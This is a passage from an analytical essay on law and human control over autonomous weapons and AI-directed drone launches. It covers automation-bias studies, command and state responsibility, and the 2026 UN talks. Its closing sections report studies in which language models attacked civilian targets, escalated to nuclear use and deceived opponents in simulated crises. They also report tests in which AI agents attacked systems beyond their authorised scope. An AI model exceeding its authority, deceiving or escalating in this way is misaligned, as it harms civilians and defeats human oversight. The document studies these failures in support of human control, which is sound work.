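In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found far more deference. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded everyone that mistakes could kill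 children, and the robot had warned that it could be wrong.

In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases in which the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67.3 per cent. Their first answers in the second experiment were right 65 per cent of the time, but after the robot disagreed their accuracy fell to 41.3 per cent, worse than guessing. Accuracy fell because the robot disagreed at random and most first answers were right, so it usually disagreed with a correct one. Participants were somewhat less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which is the safer way to err.

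Holbrook's participants were not soldiers, and the researchers did not design the task to resemble real targeting. It probably also matters that the participants had nothing left to check once the symbol had gone, whereas the cadets in the aircraft test could look again at the wings and tail. An operator with a sharp picture and some time is in a position like the cadets', but one with a blurred grey image and a label the drone gives with high confidence is closer to Holbrook's participants.

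#### Advice about how many civilians to risk

Recognising a target is only part of what a commander has to judge. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, asked 62 US military cadets to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. The cadets had already spent three months working with an adviser: 41 with a robot and 21 with a human.

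After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, even though more civilians would die, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answers. That was about half of each group: 20 of the 41 advised by the robot and 10 of the 21 advised by the human. The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians even though more soldiers would die, and 28 of the 30 changed their answers again. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds because they were asked to think again.

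The robot was no more persuasive than a human colleague, which is somewhat reassuring. But, as with a flawed classifier, one program installed across an army would influence all its commanders in the same direction.

#### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

In all these experiments, participants gave their own answer before they heard the adviser's, but an officer who approves targets usually starts from a name or picture that the software has already marked. That seems likely to increase deference, though none of the four studies tested it.

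Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a recommendation. They cite research on planning healthy meals, in which forcing people to think reduced their reliance on bad advice. An army could show the operator the picture without the drone's label and ask what she sees. The drone would then strike only if she had independently called the man an enemy fighter. This would be slower, and armies buy these systems largely for speed. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a fighter pilot who, while supervising drones in combat, overlooks the one civilian aircraft on a list of proposed targets, a likely result of haste.

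Making the machine more accurate may also weaken the check. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. If 99 of 100 recommendations are right, an operator has little reason to look hard at the next one. Deaths from error may still fall because the machine makes fewer mistakes, even though the operator will catch a smaller share of them.

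### Approving a deployment instead of a strike

A commander who must approve a drone mission can correct a bad plan, such as a search area that includes a village or a weapon that nobody has tested at dusk. One such correction could prevent more deaths than an operator who reviews pictures all night. But if the commander approves a bad plan, every strike that follows goes ahead under it. His approval also cannot correct a mistake about a particular soldier, because when he sends a drone to search a trench for six hours, he cannot see who will be standing there in the fourth hour.

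None of the experiments asked anyone to approve a deployment. The nearest evidence is how the cadets responded to descriptions of their advisers. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. A commander makes much the same judgement, because he relies on test results instead of a picture. However, the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. Paying attention to testing helps a commander only if the test report is true.

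The robot experiment is less relevant to a commander planning an operation, who has staff and often hours or days, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to rely on. The soldiers-and-civilians dilemma is more relevant because a commander who sets a limit on civilian deaths for each type of target makes that kind of choice, and the cadets' answers changed easily.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that as machines become more autonomous, the human role moves from control to command. Many Western armies already practise "mission command", in which a commander states the purpose, the constraints and the acceptable risk, and lets subordinates decide how to proceed. Hepworth and colleagues think people who demand "meaningful human control" assume a commander who micromanages machines.

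Their description fits the approval of a deployment well, but it makes the commander's knowledge more important. In mission command, trust depends on a subordinate's competence at the assigned task. A commander who has trained with a lieutenant for a year knows something about her competence and can question her about her plan. With a drone, he has a test report that somebody else wrote. A court can also try the lieutenant if she shoots a prisoner, which it cannot do with a drone.

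### The commander's own crime

In wars between states, the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to kill a soldier who has laid down his arms and surrendered. Several military powers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, have not joined the treaty, but it is a useful guide to what a prosecutor would have to prove to convict someone of this war crime.

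The prosecutor must prove both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. Under Article 30, the accused must ordinarily have acted with intent and knowledge. He must have meant to cause the deaths or been aware that they would occur in the ordinary course of events. Knowing only that they might occur is generally not enough. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, so whether recklessness is enough can depend on the court.

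A commander who sends a drone to kill prisoners is as guilty as one who orders a firing squad to shoot them. The hard cases are those in which the commander launched the drone in good faith or carelessly. The commander's approval gives a prosecutor a name, a time and perhaps a record of what the commander had read beforehand, but it does not establish criminal intent.

### Crimes by subordinates

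Commanders can also be guilty because of what their troops do. Article 28 of the Rome Statute holds a military commander responsible if:

1. forces under his effective command and control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction;
2. he knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to;
3. he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or report it for prosecution; and
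4. the crime resulted from his failure to control them properly.

Proving that a commander "should have known" is easier than proving intent, so the doctrine seems well suited to a commander who ignored warnings about a drone. The Lieber Institute's article proposes using it to hold commanders liable if they should have known that a system was likely to misidentify civilians. But the article also says the doctrine fails for autonomous weapons because it was designed for human hierarchies.

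The objection is stronger than the proposal, because Article 28 requires a crime and a drone cannot commit one, since it has no intent or knowledge in the criminal-law sense. A court that punished the commander anyway would be creating a new offence of negligently using a weapon. States could well adopt such an offence, and some national military codes already punish negligence, but Article 28 does not contain it.

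The article still applies when a human subordinate commits the crime. If a captain deliberately uses a drone to attack surrendering soldiers, and her colonel should have known and did nothing, the colonel may be guilty too.

### The state's responsibility

A state can be responsible even if nobody goes to prison. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules of state responsibility, which lawyers widely accept as customary law. A state is responsible, and owes reparation, when conduct attributable to it under international law breaches one of its obligations. Its armed forces are state organs, so their conduct is attributable to it even when they exceed their orders.

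Pacholska (2022) argues in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* that autonomous weapons leave no special gap in state responsibility. If a commander uses a weapon without being able to foresee that it will attack only lawful targets, that decision is the wrongful act and is attributable to the state. Human Rights Watch, a leading critic of these weapons, wrote in 2015 that such responsibility could be assigned "relatively easily".

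It is harder to show that the state broke a rule. Pacholska imagines a base near a front line with an automatic gun that can fire at people. One night, villagers fleeing from an armed group run towards the base, carrying machetes for protection, and do not respond to the warning lights and loudspeakers. In one version, the commander asks human sentries, who wrongly confirm that the group is hostile, and then authorises the gun to fire. In the other, a fully autonomous gun fires without human approval.

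She thinks it is defensible to say that the first version breaks no rule, because the mistake was honest and reasonable, provided the army could not feasibly have done more. In 2005 a claims commission for the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia looked for evidence of intent or other unlawful conduct before finding a state responsible for harm to civilians. Israel, New Zealand and the United States also interpret the rule of distinction as requiring some intent. Other scholars think the rule is objective, so a state breaches it whenever its forces direct an attack at civilians, however reasonable the mistake.

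In the second version, the army clearly failed to do everything feasible, since it could have asked the sentries, so the state is responsible. On Pacholska's reading, human approval can therefore reduce responsibility. Consulting the sentries did not prevent the deaths, but because the commander did so, neither he nor the state may have to answer for them. If the base had no sentries and the commander had only two seconds, the second version would look much more like the first.

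Victims may get little redress even when a breach is clear. According to the Lieber Institute's article, states can claim immunity in court, and victims may be unable to get the evidence they need if the weapon's design and training data are secret.

### Surrendering soldiers at a trench

Suppose a captain sends a drone to attack uniformed soldiers in a trench in an area that civilians left months ago. The drone has passed its reviews, her legal adviser has no objection, and according to a test report, the drone recognises raised hands. At dusk, half an hour after launch, four soldiers climb out with their hands up, and the drone kills them all.

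The activation looked lawful. What follows from the deaths depends mostly on what the captain knew:

| What the captain knew | Her own guilt under the Rome Statute | The state's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The report seemed sound, and she had no reason to doubt it | None | Possible, if others in the army were careless |
| Nobody had tested the drone at dusk, and she launched it anyway | Unlikely, because she knew only of a risk | Likely, because she neglected a feasible precaution |
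| The drone had just killed the four men, and she left it active while others surrendered | Likely, because she knew what would happen | Yes |

In the first case, the state may be responsible even though the captain is blameless. The officers who tested the drone only in daylight also belong to the armed forces, and the state had a duty to review the weapon properly. The rule on surrender also covers soldiers whom the attacker *should* have recognised as out of the fight, so the state would have to show that the mistake was reasonable as well as honest.

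The captain in the last case is guilty because of what she did after launch, when she had a video link and could have stopped the drone. Without the link, she would never have seen the first four deaths, and a prosecutor could rely only on what she knew at launch. An army that removes the link therefore removes both a check on the weapon and some of the evidence against its own officers.

Her colonel is guilty under Article 28 only if she committed a crime and he failed in his duty to control her. In the first two cases, there is probably no crime he could be held responsible for.

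#### Without the captain

If the drones at the trench take off under a standing order, the general who signed it months ago replaces the captain as the person to hold responsible. He may have known far less than the captain about who would be there, so his intent is harder to prove. But he could have suspended the order at any time. If he learned from reports that the drones were killing men who surrendered, and he left the order in force, he would be in much the same position as the captain who watched the video.

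Under a delegated launch, an AI system in charge of the sector picks the trench and activates the drone. The officer who put the system in charge may never have heard of the trench. To convict her of a crime of her own, a prosecutor would have to show she knew that the system would kill surrendering soldiers in the ordinary course of events, which is difficult unless it had done so before. Article 28 would not apply, since neither the system nor the drone can commit a crime. The state could still be held responsible. The officer is one of its organs, so the state committed a breach if she handed over the decision without good grounds to expect lawful attacks. Because her decision covered a whole sector for weeks, an investigator would have to ask whether anyone could have had such grounds.

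A launch without authority is different, because no official decided to use the weapon. Pacholska notes that lawyers usually treat a launch caused by a simple mechanical fault as *force majeure*, an event beyond the state's control that excuses the state. An overlooked design flaw may result from a careless weapons review. But if a well-tested system launches the drone for reasons nobody could have foreseen, a court may have no human act to attribute the deaths to.

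### The responsibility gap

Sparrow gave the best-known version of this worry in *Killer Robots*, a 2007 article. He argued that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for wrongful deaths in it. With a sufficiently autonomous weapon, he thought, each candidate drops out:

- The programmers may have warned the army of the weapon's limits, and they cannot predict what it will do once it learns from experience.
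- The commander does not control which targets it chooses, so it is unfair to blame him for its choice.
- The machine cannot be punished in any meaningful sense, because it cannot suffer.

Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons, however accurate they were. Even if a drone killed half as many civilians as human soldiers do, nobody could be held responsible for the deaths it caused.

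One reply is that the commander did choose to launch the weapon. If nobody has tested the drone at dusk, the captain is to blame for launching it then, even though she did not choose the four men as targets. This reply works for today's weapons, which attack classes of target that humans have defined. It is a weaker reason to hold a commander responsible when a well-tested weapon fails for reasons nobody understands. Pacholska herself thinks it would be unfair to try that commander in a military court.

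Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied in 2016 that Sparrow had asked the wrong question, and that the crucial issue was whether the weapons distribute risk fairly, which regulators can influence through standards for design and manufacture. People already accept something similar with medicines. A properly tested medicine will kill a few patients, and there may be nobody to blame for their deaths. The comparison is weaker in war because patients benefit from medicines and can usually refuse them, while the herdsman gets nothing from the drone and has no say in its use.

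Responsibility gaps can also arise when humans make the decision. The sentries in Pacholska's example honestly mistook the villagers for attackers, and nobody was guilty. Sparrow could answer that there was at least someone to question, and that an investigator could establish that the mistake was reasonable. That defence of human approval is more modest than his original argument but easier to sustain, because it requires a person who can explain the decision and does not assume that someone is guilty of every wrongful death.

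Sparrow's critics have the better case when a commander chose to deploy the weapon, because a court can judge that choice. Sparrow's argument is stronger against delegated launches, and strongest against a launch that nobody authorised.

### Treating the weapon like an organ of the state

Pacholska suggests that international law could close part of the gap by treating a "fully autonomous" weapon as an agent of the state that fielded it. The weapon's conduct would then be attributed to that state, as a soldier's or an official's is. By "fully autonomous" she means a lethal system that can change its own rules of operation beyond limits set in advance. She stresses that no such weapons exist and that many military experts regard them as fantasy.

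Pacholska builds on a 1949 opinion in which the International Court of Justice defined an agent of the United Nations broadly, as any person through whom the organisation acts. The judges had humans in mind, and she acknowledges that nobody has ever applied the idea to a machine. She proposes extending it to machines as a change to the law. The machine would gain no rights or duties, and nobody would put it on trial.

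Her main motive is fairness to commanders. At present, the state's responsibility depends on a human having done something wrong, so victims have to show that the commander broke the law, whereas under her proposal they could point directly to what the weapon did. The proposal would also help with an unauthorised launch. A state answers for soldiers who disobey orders, and if the same rule covered the weapon, the state could not avoid responsibility by proving that no officer had sent the drone.

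However, state responsibility requires a breach as well as attribution, and Pacholska finds it defensible that the rule of distinction requires some intent. A drone has none, so a state could accept attribution of the drone's conduct and still deny that the conduct broke the rule. She leaves open how the rules for human state organs would need to change for machines. The surrender rule would cause less trouble, because it depends on whether the attacker should have recognised the surrender. A court would still have to decide what a machine "should" recognise, perhaps by comparing it with a competent soldier who saw the same things.

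States could avoid the problem by agreeing to pay for certain harm regardless of fault. They have already agreed to this for space objects. If a satellite falls on someone's house, the state that launched it must pay for the damage, even if nobody was careless. Under a similar rule for autonomous weapons, the families of the four soldiers would have to prove only that the men had surrendered and whose drone killed them.

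## Whether an AI system could take the commander's place

Compensating the families of the four soldiers would not settle whether the army was allowed to let software send the drone. Suppose a headquarters has put an AI system in charge of a sector that includes the trench, the village and the country road. At two in the morning, the system does what a captain would ordinarily do. It decides that an attack is worthwhile, chooses a drone, sets its search area and launches it.

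Whether the law lets an AI system take the commander's place is a separate question from how well the system would do the job. An army might break the law by using a system even if it launched only attacks that a good captain would have approved. The law might also permit the use of a system that no sensible officer would trust.

### Arguments that the law requires a human

No treaty on the conduct of war explicitly requires a human to decide to launch an attack. Lawyers who think the law of war reserves that decision to humans have to infer this from rules on other matters. By contrast, the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic explicitly required every moving vehicle to have a driver, and states later amended it to allow automated driving.

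Article 57 of Additional Protocol I is the most direct evidence for the view that a commander must be human, because it addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". "Those who" ordinarily means people, and the duties that follow assume someone who can expect harm and anticipate an advantage. If software makes the decision, nobody fits that description at that moment. Strictly read, the article sets duties for people who plan or decide upon attacks, and doesn't forbid an army to leave both tasks to software. But it would be strange if an army could escape these duties by removing the people who owe them.

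Article 43 requires armed forces to be under a command that answers to the state for the conduct of its subordinates. Software can't answer to anyone for what the drones it controls do. Stop Killer Robots, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), told the treaty talks in Geneva that chains of command "will and must always be human". But Article 43 describes how a force is organised and does not specify who makes each decision within it. An army in which a colonel supervises the AI system and can switch it off arguably still has a responsible command, so Article 43 clearly rules out only a force with software in overall command.

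Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argued in a 2016 essay that armies have what they call an obligation to exercise discretion in warfare. They borrow the idea from administrative law, the law that governs officials. An official who decides on licences may not settle every application in advance by a rigid rule, but must consider each case and be willing to change his mind. An army that decides whom to kill has far more power over people than a licensing office, so Lieblich and Benvenisti think it owes them at least as much consideration. In their view, a machine only carries out a decision its makers fixed earlier, so using one is wrong even when it picks the right target.

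This explains why a standing order seems worse the older it gets. But it would also count against shelling a grid square, which the law allows even though the gunners do not consider each soldier in it. AI systems have also changed since 2016. A language model that reads tonight's reports may reach a conclusion that nobody wrote down beforehand, which looks less like applying a rigid rule. Lieblich and Benvenisti could answer that discretion requires a person who can reconsider, but they would then need a separate defence of requiring a human, because that requirement would no longer follow from the rigidity of machines.

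The ICRC holds that humans must determine whether attacks are lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. According to an automatic, unofficial transcript of the September 2026 talks, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC's delegate agreed with Switzerland, Ireland and France that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. It requires humans to control the weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack". A captain who sends a drone over an empty desert for two hours can control its effects without watching it, but an officer who hands over a sector for a month can't, because she does not know what the specific attacks will be.

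### Arguments that only compliance matters

On the opposing view, the law of war requires armies to attack only lawful targets, avoid excessive civilian harm and take every feasible precaution, and it does not matter whether a human or a machine meets these requirements. Making an army use a human who is less careful than the machine would, on this view, put the civilians the law exists to protect at greater risk.

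William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, holds a demanding version of this view. He thinks that where no human is in a position to make the determinations the law requires before an attack, a system may be used only if it can make them itself. The ICRC would prohibit such use outright. In practice, the two positions might rule out the same systems for years, since Boothby's standard would require a machine to judge proportionality as well as recognise a tank.

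Sari describes target selection as staff narrowing down a pool of candidates in stages, so that even a fully autonomous weapon performs only the last part of the process. He notes that such weapons are widely assumed not to define their own target sets; a human chooses a category, such as "enemy radars", and the weapon finds one. The AI system in charge of the sector would choose the category too. Arguments that an autonomous weapon is lawful because a human has already made the legal judgement about the category therefore do not apply to a delegated launch.

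Statements by American diplomats support both sides. In September they told the expert group that the rules on attacks apply regardless of the technology used, according to a United Nations transcript, which fits the view that compliance is what counts. But they also objected to draft wording about attacks "by" autonomous weapons, saying that such weapons "are not persons" and are only the means by which someone attacks. If that is so, every lawful attack needs an identifiable attacker other than the machine.

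As the compliance view holds, no treaty expressly bans an AI system from taking the commander's place. But the rules impose duties, and a machine cannot owe a duty, which is a problem for that view. The rules are probably better read as requiring a human to decide on an attack and have grounds to expect it to be lawful. It is much less certain how far in advance the human may decide and how much one decision may cover.

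### Which launches would be lawful

A standing order can satisfy that reading, because the general who signed it decided on the attacks. But he must have grounds to expect every attack to be lawful for as long as the order lasts. An order to attack vehicles that cross a closed stretch of border tonight could meet this standard. The same order would be much harder to defend after three months, because refugees may have found the crossing by then. The ICRC's requirement to assess all possible strikes in advance would rule out most long orders. On the compliance view, a longer order could be lawful if the drones could tell a refugee's van from an army lorry.

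For a delegated launch, the result depends on which view is right, unless the delegation is very narrow. Warships have delegated one kind of firing decision to the Phalanx gun since 1980, and Sari notes that more than twenty states besides the United States have adopted it. The crew decides to switch it on, and a missile flying at a warship is a lawful target whatever the circumstances, so the crew can foresee what the gun will attack. An AI system that could launch only against missile-guidance radars in an empty desert for one night would be similar.

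At the broad end, the officer who gives the system the village and the road for a month has made a decision, but with no particular attack in mind and little idea of what the attacks will be. The ICRC would call this an unlawful delegation. Boothby's condition would permit it if the system could make every determination a captain would have made. An army that relied on that condition without testing the system on those determinations would have a weak case under either view.

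An unauthorized launch is a difficult case for the compliance view. Suppose the system launches a drone that no order covers, and the drone happens to kill only enemy soldiers who are still fighting. Judged by its result, the attack broke no targeting rule. But nobody took the precautions that Article 57 requires, so it makes little sense to call the attack lawful. It makes only slightly more sense to say that the machine broke the law.

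### The text of September 2026

States have discussed these questions for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Between 2024 and 2026, their group of experts spent 30 days in formal meetings on a list of elements for a possible instrument on autonomous weapons.

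Drafts from the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the CCW GGE on LAWS) called for an "assessment of legal obligations by a human", and the phrase was still there in June 2026. Someone who wants to reserve the decision to humans can read it as requiring a person to judge whether each attack is lawful. Under that reading, the system in charge of the sector may not launch anything on its own judgement.

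But a person can assess legal obligations without assessing a particular attack. A lawyer does this when reviewing the system before the war, as does an officer who programs it to stay a kilometre from any village. On this reading, a human works out what the law requires, and the software may later apply the answer during an attack. The phrase doesn't specify when the assessment must take place or what it must cover. Diplomats often value such vagueness because both sides can accept the wording.

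States resumed the argument in the final week over paragraph 36, on the human role. The chair proposed changing the draft report's phrase "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Israel welcomed the change because the original phrase could suggest ongoing human control over the weapon. Its delegate said humans might also exercise judgement through a system's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom thought human mechanisms were only one kind of control that compliance might need, while Portugal held that control must be inherently human.

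The dispute over word order reflected a disagreement about when people must exercise judgement. One proposal would have required them to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that nobody could do this in air defence, where incoming threats arrive within seconds. Bangladesh had the opposite concern, that a reference to "indirect" control would allow human involvement to become remote or merely procedural. Canada wanted humans to decide how much control the circumstances required, and accepted that they might act before or during an attack.

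Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that the group had reached consensus on the night of 4 September. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) quotes part of the adopted definition, which covers weapons that can find, choose and attack targets "in a way that results in loss of life" without a human operator intervening.

Lundgren and Wood consider this definition far too broad. It covers even a gun that only shoots down missiles, since the wreckage may fall on a town and kill someone. But the breadth is useful for a delegated launch. Because the definition depends on what a weapon can do, it covers the drone at the trench whether a captain or a program sent it.

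The following week, the chair described the other elements to a preparatory meeting for the review conference, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They include requiring control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, and provisions on responsibility. They also require that people be able to understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances, which would be hard to achieve with a system that decides for itself when and where to attack.

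Pakistan had explained during the negotiations why such requirements matter. The draft of paragraph 36 at the time asked humans to determine from a weapon's anticipated effects that its use would comply with the law. Pakistan's delegate argued that they cannot do this unless the weapon's behaviour is predictable, and that nobody can hold individuals to account afterwards unless investigators can trace and explain what the weapon did. The officer in charge of the sector would need to predict both what the system decides before launch and what the drones do afterwards.

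The adopted text does not settle whether a human must decide. The group agreed on it without prejudging whether any instrument would be binding. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record just before the adoption that it understood "control and human judgement" to set no new legal standard and not to require constant direct human control. Turkey also understood one paragraph to allow autonomous functions within limits that a human had authorised in advance. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

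### The November conference

The parties met again in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for the review conference, held every five years. NetNewsLedger reported in *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. The conference did not agree to negotiations, but gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument. According to A News, the experts will also recommend what legal status it should have, and a binding protocol remains possible.

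Delegations argued over individual words. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some objected to "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument instead. Rain Liivoja, a director of the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, said nobody wanted the decision but everyone could grudgingly live with it.

#### The United States and Russia

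The United States opposed a commitment to binding rules. In September, its diplomats argued that the law of war already governs attacks by any means, and that several draft paragraphs misstated or duplicated that law. If a new treaty restated the rule on indiscriminate attacks in slightly different words, lawyers would have to work out whether the difference meant anything. This is a fair objection to loose drafting, but a weaker response to people who think the existing rules are unclear about machines that make decisions, since precise new wording could resolve that uncertainty.

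Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm war causes. It accepted that human control is important for ensuring compliance with the law, but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. A state could then decide that a general's standing order, or an officer's choice to switch on a system for a month, was enough control.

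#### Supporters of a treaty

About 100 countries backed binding rules on a short timetable, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*. A month earlier, 163 states had approved a resolution at the UN General Assembly's First Committee that called for negotiating an instrument. Support for talks is wide, but a General Assembly vote can't overcome a veto at the talks in Geneva.

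Austria argues that without common rules, states will interpret the law in more and more different ways until it is undermined. Panama adds that human control is needed to establish who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon violates the law. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol and accused some states of using the consensus rule to block progress.

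The ICRC wanted the elements themselves to go further. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it repeated its call for a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people, and proposed that armies use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. As an example of an object that is not, it gave a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops and then returns. A weapon set to attack the bus might strike it when the passengers were civilians again.

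These limits would remove most of the danger of a delegated launch, even though they don't restrict who decides to launch. If the system in charge of the sector could send drones only against tanks and military radars, it could not send them after the man on the road. It could still start attacks that no human had considered, and some of those attacks would kill crews and bystanders.

In these debates, even the governments most opposed to new rules described people as planning missions, setting limits or activating weapons. Nobody argued that software should decide by itself when an attack begins. A future treaty could therefore probably require a human to make the decision to deploy a weapon without banning anything these governments have publicly defended. They might still refuse to put that requirement in writing, since armies may later want the option of leaving the decision to software.

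### What a deployment decision demands

An officer who deploys an autonomous weapon has to judge a situation that doesn't exist yet. A classifier can identify who is on a road now, but she needs to know who will be there at four in the morning. That may depend on a funeral in the next village or on whether families have started to move because of rumours of an offensive. She also has to decide whether a trench is worth attacking tonight, which depends on what her own side plans to do tomorrow and sometimes on what a government hopes to negotiate next week.

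After the launch, the commander has to notice when the facts have changed and call the drone back if she can. This depends partly on temperament, because people who have spent a night planning an attack are reluctant to abandon it, and a good commander will abandon it anyway. She will also often decide not to attack at all.

A standing order has none of these abilities. The software only has to detect vehicles that cross a line, and the general made all the judgements on the day he signed the order. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 2 per cent chance each day that something makes the order wrong, such as a truce or a reopened market. If the days are independent, the chance that the order is still right after *n* days is 0.98 to the power *n*, which is 87 per cent after a week and 16 per cent after 90 days. An easy remedy is to have the order expire every few days unless the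 general looks at the latest reports and signs it again.

If an AI system is to make the launch decision, it must itself have the abilities that decision requires. The best argument for giving it the job is that it could know more than the captain. Unlike the drone, the system would run at headquarters, where it could read every intercept and patrol report, including the note that a soldier had telephoned to surrender. A tired captain might miss that note. In air defence, as Singapore pointed out, there may also be no time for a person to decide.

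Sari also reports that only individual targeting tasks have been automated so far. Nobody has a record of how software performs when it runs the whole process, and such a record would be hard to build. Engineers can test a classifier against pictures that people have already labelled, but experienced officers disagree about whether the trench was worth attacking, so there is no agreed answer to test against. And if the system decides against an attack, nobody finds out what the attack would have done.

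### Language models in simulated command

Researchers have started to test general-purpose language models on parts of the commander's role. The easiest part is recognising a plainly illegal order. John Mavi and colleagues (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, gave eight leading models requests that explicitly violated the law of war. Most of the models refused, though some gave much clearer explanations than others. A standard safety instruction improved most models' explanations.

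A model that refuses a request to bomb a hospital may still choose civilian targets when it directs a war. Toby Drinkall (2025) tested this in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, using 90 simulated crises in three regions. Versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose what to attack over several turns. All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini chose 0.90.

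The models also became less careful as a crisis went on. The average number of simulated civilian casualties they accepted rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. This increase matters more for a delegated launch than the overall average, because an army would leave the system in charge for days or weeks. A short test before deployment could miss the change.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games. The models were sophisticated enough to plan ahead and try to deceive each other, but none ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under severe pressure, and at most they reduced the level of violence.

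These games are a poor basis for estimating how often AI systems would err in real command. The models were general-purpose products not trained for military command, and newer ones have since replaced most of them. A model may also treat a simulated crisis as a story in which something dramatic has to happen. Both studies set models against models, so they don't show how officers would have done in the same positions, and officers in war games are not always restrained either.

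Still, the models are weak in the abilities that a deployment decision needs most. Drinkall's models failed to keep civilian harm within steady limits, and Payne's did not back down. Better image recognition would not fix either problem. An army that wants to delegate launches would have to show that its own system has overcome both, in long exercises that compare it with officers given the same reports. Until an army does so, delegation is defensible on grounds of competence only for narrow tasks such as missile defence, where there is little to foresee or weigh.

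### Agents that exceed their authority

A commander also has to stay within the rules of engagement, and an able officer who ignored them would be dangerous. Evidence from 2026 suggests that leading AI agents (systems that take a series of actions towards a goal without approval for each one) do not always respect such limits.

The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. In about three in ten runs, the model attacked simulated computer systems outside the scope of its task, unprompted, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The same month, OpenAI shelved the release of the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after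 internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

Neither case involved a weapon. The British tests took place in simulation, and researchers had removed protections that the public version has. A military system might run on different software with far fewer ways to act, and there is no public evidence that any army has let models like these launch drones. The rate of three in ten is therefore almost useless for estimating how often an AI commander would exceed its orders.

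The type of failure does transfer. Both models sometimes crossed a boundary they had been given while working on a task. An AI system in charge of a sector would also have an objective, such as stopping enemy supplies, and a list of places and people it must leave alone. Even a low failure rate could matter. If the system made 300 decisions an hour and exceeded its authority once in 10,000 decisions, it would do so about every 33 hours.

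The risk is smaller for a standing order, because a program that launches a drone when radar detects a vehicle has no goal that it could pursue in other ways. Although it can malfunction, it can't decide to also attack a depot in the next valley to make the border safer.

Such incidents also make it harder for an officer to claim ignorance. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) apply the ordinary law of negligence to organisations that use AI agents. They write that harm is foreseeable if someone could have foreseen that *kind* of harm, even if not exactly how it would happen. Published cases of agents exceeding their instructions have made harm from such behaviour foreseeable. They conclude that no responsible official could authorise such an agent without a way to limit its authority and revoke it. The same reasoning fits the duty to take feasible precautions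 under the law of war, although negligence is a separate body of law. An officer who gave an AI system access to armed drones in late 2026 could not plausibly claim that nobody had imagined it might exceed its orders.

Blycha and colleagues also point out that technical checks can establish that a system had permission to use a tool, but not who gave it the legal authority to act or whether that grant was valid. If the drone were launched without authority, its computer might still receive a genuine command from the sector's AI system, with the correct password. The log would show nothing unusual except that no officer had ordered an attack.

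An AI system that launches attacks outside its orders may choose its targets well, but its commanders can't rely on it to do so again or plan around what it will do next. They may not learn of the attack in time to call it off. They can test beforehand whether the system will exceed its orders, but a test won't cover every situation it meets in a war. A physical switch on the launch boxes that only a person can operate is safer because it works even if the tests missed something, though the army loses the speed it wanted from the system.

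## How the answer depends on who controls the system

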